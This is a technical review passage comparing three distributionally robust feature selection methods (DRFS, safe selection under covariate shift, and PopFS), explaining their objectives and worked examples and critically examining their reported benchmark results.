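A health system may want to cut a long pilot questionnaire down to a few questions that every clinic will ask. Each clinic can then train its own model on the answers. In *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* (DRFS), Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025) look for the k features that minimise the highest error across populations when each population has its own model. Group DRO instead trains one model for all populations.

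Trying every subset of features is impractical, so DRFS lets a feature be partly included by adding random noise with variance vⱼ to feature j. A variance of zero keeps the feature intact, and a very large one hides it. Multiplying the feature by 0.5 wouldn't work, because a model can double the feature's weight and lose nothing.

The method first fits one model per population on all the features. Let μ(X) be the best prediction from the full features X, and let S be the noisy copy of X. DRFS then measures how much of the prediction survives the noise:

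signal kept = average of ( E[μ(X) | S] )².

DRFS estimates E[μ(X) | S] by averaging the first model's predictions over training rows near S, giving more weight to closer rows. This formula is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust all the noise variances without retraining any model. Each step increases the signal kept in the population that retains the least, while a penalty favours more noise overall. At the end, DRFS keeps the k features with the smallest variances.

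For a linear model with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the signal kept is Σ wⱼ²/(1 + vⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and vⱼ is the variance of its noise. A feature with weight 8 contributes 64 without noise, 32 when v = 1 and 0.64 when v = 99. A weight of −8 contributes the same amount, so a feature whose weight has opposite signs in two populations contributes to the signal in both.

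The first synthetic test uses this property. It has 15 features and three populations:

- A (40% of the data) has weights of 8, 6, −4, 3 and 2 on features 0 to 4.
- B (35%) has the same weights with the signs reversed, plus 8 and 6 on features 5 and 6.
- C (25%) has weights of 10, 8, 6 and −5 on features 7 to 10.

In the pooled data, feature 0 has an average weight of 0.40 × 8 − 0.35 × 8 = 0.4, compared with 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for feature 7. An ordinary LASSO therefore leaves out feature 0, although it is the strongest feature in A. The table shows the mean squared error of neural networks trained on five selected features, where an error of 1 means the features are useless. The DRO versions of the LASSO and XGBoost repeatedly refit one model, giving more weight to the populations with the highest error.

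| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRFS | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.279 |
| DRO LASSO | 0.507 | 0.289 | 0.276 |
| DRO XGBoost | 0.511 | 0.289 | 0.276 |
| LASSO | 1.009 | 0.574 | 0.108 |
| XGBoost | 1.014 | 0.570 | 0.131 |

DRFS chose features 0, 1, 5, 7 and 8 in all three runs. For ideal models and independent features, this is the best possible set, with a worst-group error of 1 − 164/229 = 0.284.

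DRFS did less well in other tests. When Swaroop and colleagues added 35 columns of noise, its error in B rose to 0.581, while the DRO LASSO's highest error was 0.416. In another synthetic test with 50 features, DRFS had a highest error of 0.601, compared with 0.473 for the plain LASSO.

Another gap in the theory is that the simplified objective can misidentify the worst population. A population's error equals its average squared outcome minus the signal kept. The paper drops the first term because it doesn't depend on the noise, and calls the simplified problem equivalent, but that term can differ between populations. If one population has an average squared outcome of 1 and keeps 0.5 of signal, and another has 4 and keeps 2, their errors are 0.5 and 2. The second has the larger error, but the simplified objective treats the first as worst because it keeps less signal. Rescaling each population's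 outcomes to the same average square fixes this. The errors of about 1 for useless features in A suggest that the researchers did this in the first synthetic test.

One test on real data used five of the 44 features in the UCI Adult census table to predict whether people earned over $50,000. DRFS reached 91.8% accuracy for women and 78.6% for men, compared with at most 90.4% and 72.0% for the other methods. In another test, on household income in California, Florida and New York, the features DRFS chose explained 96.7% to 98.5% of the variance, compared with 68.8% to 76.6% for the DRO LASSO and at most 5% for XGBoost. These results are suspicious because income is rarely so predictable. One of the columns may nearly determine it, but then XGBoost should have ranked that column first.

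### Features that no allowed reweighting would select

A manufacturer may have to decide which sensors to build into a device before it knows where customers will use it. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by removing only features that provably no customer's model would use. It assumes that each customer fits a linear model with a LASSO penalty, and that customers differ only by covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome doesn't.

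The method represents a shift in population by giving each training row a weight. A row with weight 1.1 stands for inputs that are 10% more common in use than in the training data. Every weight must lie between 1 − τ and 1 + τ, and the weights must add up to the number of rows. The theorem linking the LASSO to robust regression concerns disturbances to the columns of the table, whereas this method reweights its rows. The device needs every feature that the LASSO would select under at least one allowed set of weights.

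There are infinitely many sets of weights, so the software can't train a model for each. It uses the rule that decides when the LASSO drops a feature. With squared loss, feature j gets zero weight if

|Σ wᵢ · 2rᵢ · xᵢⱼ| < λ,

where wᵢ is the weight of row i, rᵢ is the model's error on it, xᵢⱼ is the feature's value and λ is the penalty strength. A feature that has little correlation with the remaining errors isn't worth adding.

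Changing the weights changes the errors by only a limited amount. The method trains one model on the original data, calculates how far the errors could move under any allowed weights, and turns this into a safety margin for each feature. It removes a feature if the original sum plus the margin is below λ. With λ = 10 and a margin of 3, it removes a feature with a sum of 4 but keeps one with a sum of 8. The original model gives both a coefficient of zero, but some reweighting might select the second.

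The margin is cautious because it is calculated with the worst weights for different parts of the calculation separately, even if no single set of weights is worst for all of them. The method can therefore keep features that no customer would use, but it never removes one that the LASSO would select after an allowed shift.

Hanada and colleagues tested the method on 16 datasets with between 12 and 2,000 features. They report only the share of features removed, which was larger for small shifts and strong penalties. They did not measure accuracy, because the guarantee implies that removing these features leaves each customer's model unchanged. That model could still be inaccurate for some people, since it is only guaranteed to match a LASSO trained on all the features.

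The shifts in these tests were tiny. The weight changes across a whole dataset could add up to at most 1, so each weight could move by an average of about 0.002% on the largest dataset, with 52,397 rows, and 1.6% on the smallest, with 62. By comparison, if the lender's share of short files rose from 10% to 11%, those rows would need a weight of 1.1, a change of 10%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover populations A and B in the DRFS test, where the same features have opposite effects, unless the population is itself a feature. It doesn't cover evasion either, because the attack changes the relation between inputs and labels. For example, a disguised spam email has the features of legitimate mail but is still spam.

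### Searching with an adjustable preference for fairness

The strict worst-group objective ignores everyone outside the worst group, and an average can ignore small groups. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, let the user choose a point in between. Their method, PopFS, also selects one set of k features and lets each population train its own model. It gives each population a utility, the share of error that the features remove compared with a constant prediction, and combines the utilities in a power mean:

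( Σ ρᵢ uᵢ^α )^(1/α).

Here uᵢ is the utility of population i, ρᵢ is its weight and α sets how much the worst-served populations count. The lender's two feature sets show the effect. Suppose half of each group would default, so that a constant prediction is wrong 50% of the time. Set A cuts this error rate to 5% for long files and 40% for short ones, which gives utilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Set B gives 0.7 and 0.6. With population weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the results are:

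| α | Type of mean | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The preference switches from A to B between α = 0 and α = −1. (At α = 0 the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean.)

By default, PopFS trains a "teacher" model on all the features in each population, then calculates utilities from how well a model with only k features reproduces the teacher's predictions, rather than the true outcomes. This avoids treating a population as badly served just because its outcomes are hard to predict with any features. But if the teacher is poor, for instance because the population is small, a feature set can score well because a model using it reproduces the teacher's poor predictions.

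PopFS searches for features in three stages. It first ranks the features by their covariance with the teachers' predictions and keeps a broad pool. Next, it fits a sparse linear model to all populations together, with separate weights for each population but a penalty that encourages shared features. Finally, it starts from the top k features and tries swapping one at a time. It estimates the benefit of each swap with a quick formula and retrains models only for the most promising ones. It accepts a swap only if the swap improves the power mean on validation data.

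The first stage can discard two features that are useful only together, such as message language and user language in the earlier spam example. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this. The later swaps can't bring back a feature that the first stage removed.

They tested PopFS on eight ways of splitting data into populations. The table shows four of them, with six features and α = 0. In each cell, the first number is the average reduction in error compared with a constant prediction, and the second is the reduction for the worst-served population.

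| Task and populations | PopFS | LASSO | DRFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in children's blood, 3 age bands | 0.284 / 0.238 | 0.231 / 0.181 | 0.189 / 0.144 |
| Income, 10 states | 0.689 / 0.530 | 0.675 / 0.529 | 0.092 / 0.049 |
| Credit risk, 3 credit-file ages | 0.041 / 0.027 | 0.041 / 0.023 | 0.031 / 0.016 |
| Covid-19 hospital admissions, 43 states | 0.731 / 0.333 | 0.667 / 0.257 | not finished in 24 hours |

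DRFS did worse than the plain LASSO on both measures in all seven splits it finished, even though the LASSO doesn't account for populations. The DRFS paper reported the opposite result on state incomes, but it used different states and columns. Bryan Wilder is an author of both papers, so a reimplementation that was unfair to DRFS is unlikely to explain the difference.

### The 22% and 40% gains

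The paper claims improvements of up to 22% in both average and worst-population performance. The 22% is the improvement in average performance for children's blood lead, 0.284 against 0.233 for the DRO LASSO, the strongest method from outside the paper. The median improvement over the eight splits is 5%. The claim understates the improvement for the worst-served population, which the results table implies is 27% for blood lead (0.238 against 0.187) and 30% for Covid-19.

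A 22% larger reduction in error can correspond to a much smaller difference in the error itself. On children's blood lead, the appendix gives a mean squared error of 0.797 for PopFS and 0.812 for the best outside method, a difference of about 2%. On credit risk, plain LASSO had slightly lower error than PopFS, both on average and in the worst population.

The 40% gain comes from comparing PopFS at two values of α. In the Covid-19 study, lowering α from 1 to −1 raised the worst state's result from about 0.16 to 0.22 and left the average near 0.64. That study used different settings from the main test, in which PopFS reached 0.333 for the worst state and 0.731 on average. Over all eight splits, lowering α from 0 to −1 improved the worst population's result by roughly 11% with almost no change in the average, which is better evidence that α works as intended.

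PopFS also loses its lead in some tests with ten features. In three of the six splits where the methods could choose different features, at least one outside method scored higher on its worst population. In the split of the Adult data by race and sex, whose smallest group has 294 people, PopFS scored 0.004, compared with 0.021 for plain XGBoost.

### Information needed in advance

The three methods differ in what they need to know about the populations.

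| Method | Needed before selection |
|---|---|
| DRFS | A list of populations, labelled data from each and the number of features to keep |
| Safe selection | The largest allowed change in row weights, the LASSO penalty and the assumption that only the mix of inputs will change |
| PopFS | The same as DRFS, plus the populations' weights and α |

After deployment, DRFS and PopFS also require knowing each person's population to apply the right model. Neither has any guarantee for a population missing from the list, and Lyu and colleagues leave new and changing populations to future work.

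The list of groups can also be too coarse. Feature set B's 80% accuracy for short credit files could be 90% for half of those applicants and 70% for the other half, and a worst-group search wouldn't detect the difference unless someone had listed the two halves separately. Safe selection needs no list of groups, but someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow, and allowing a larger shift means keeping more features.
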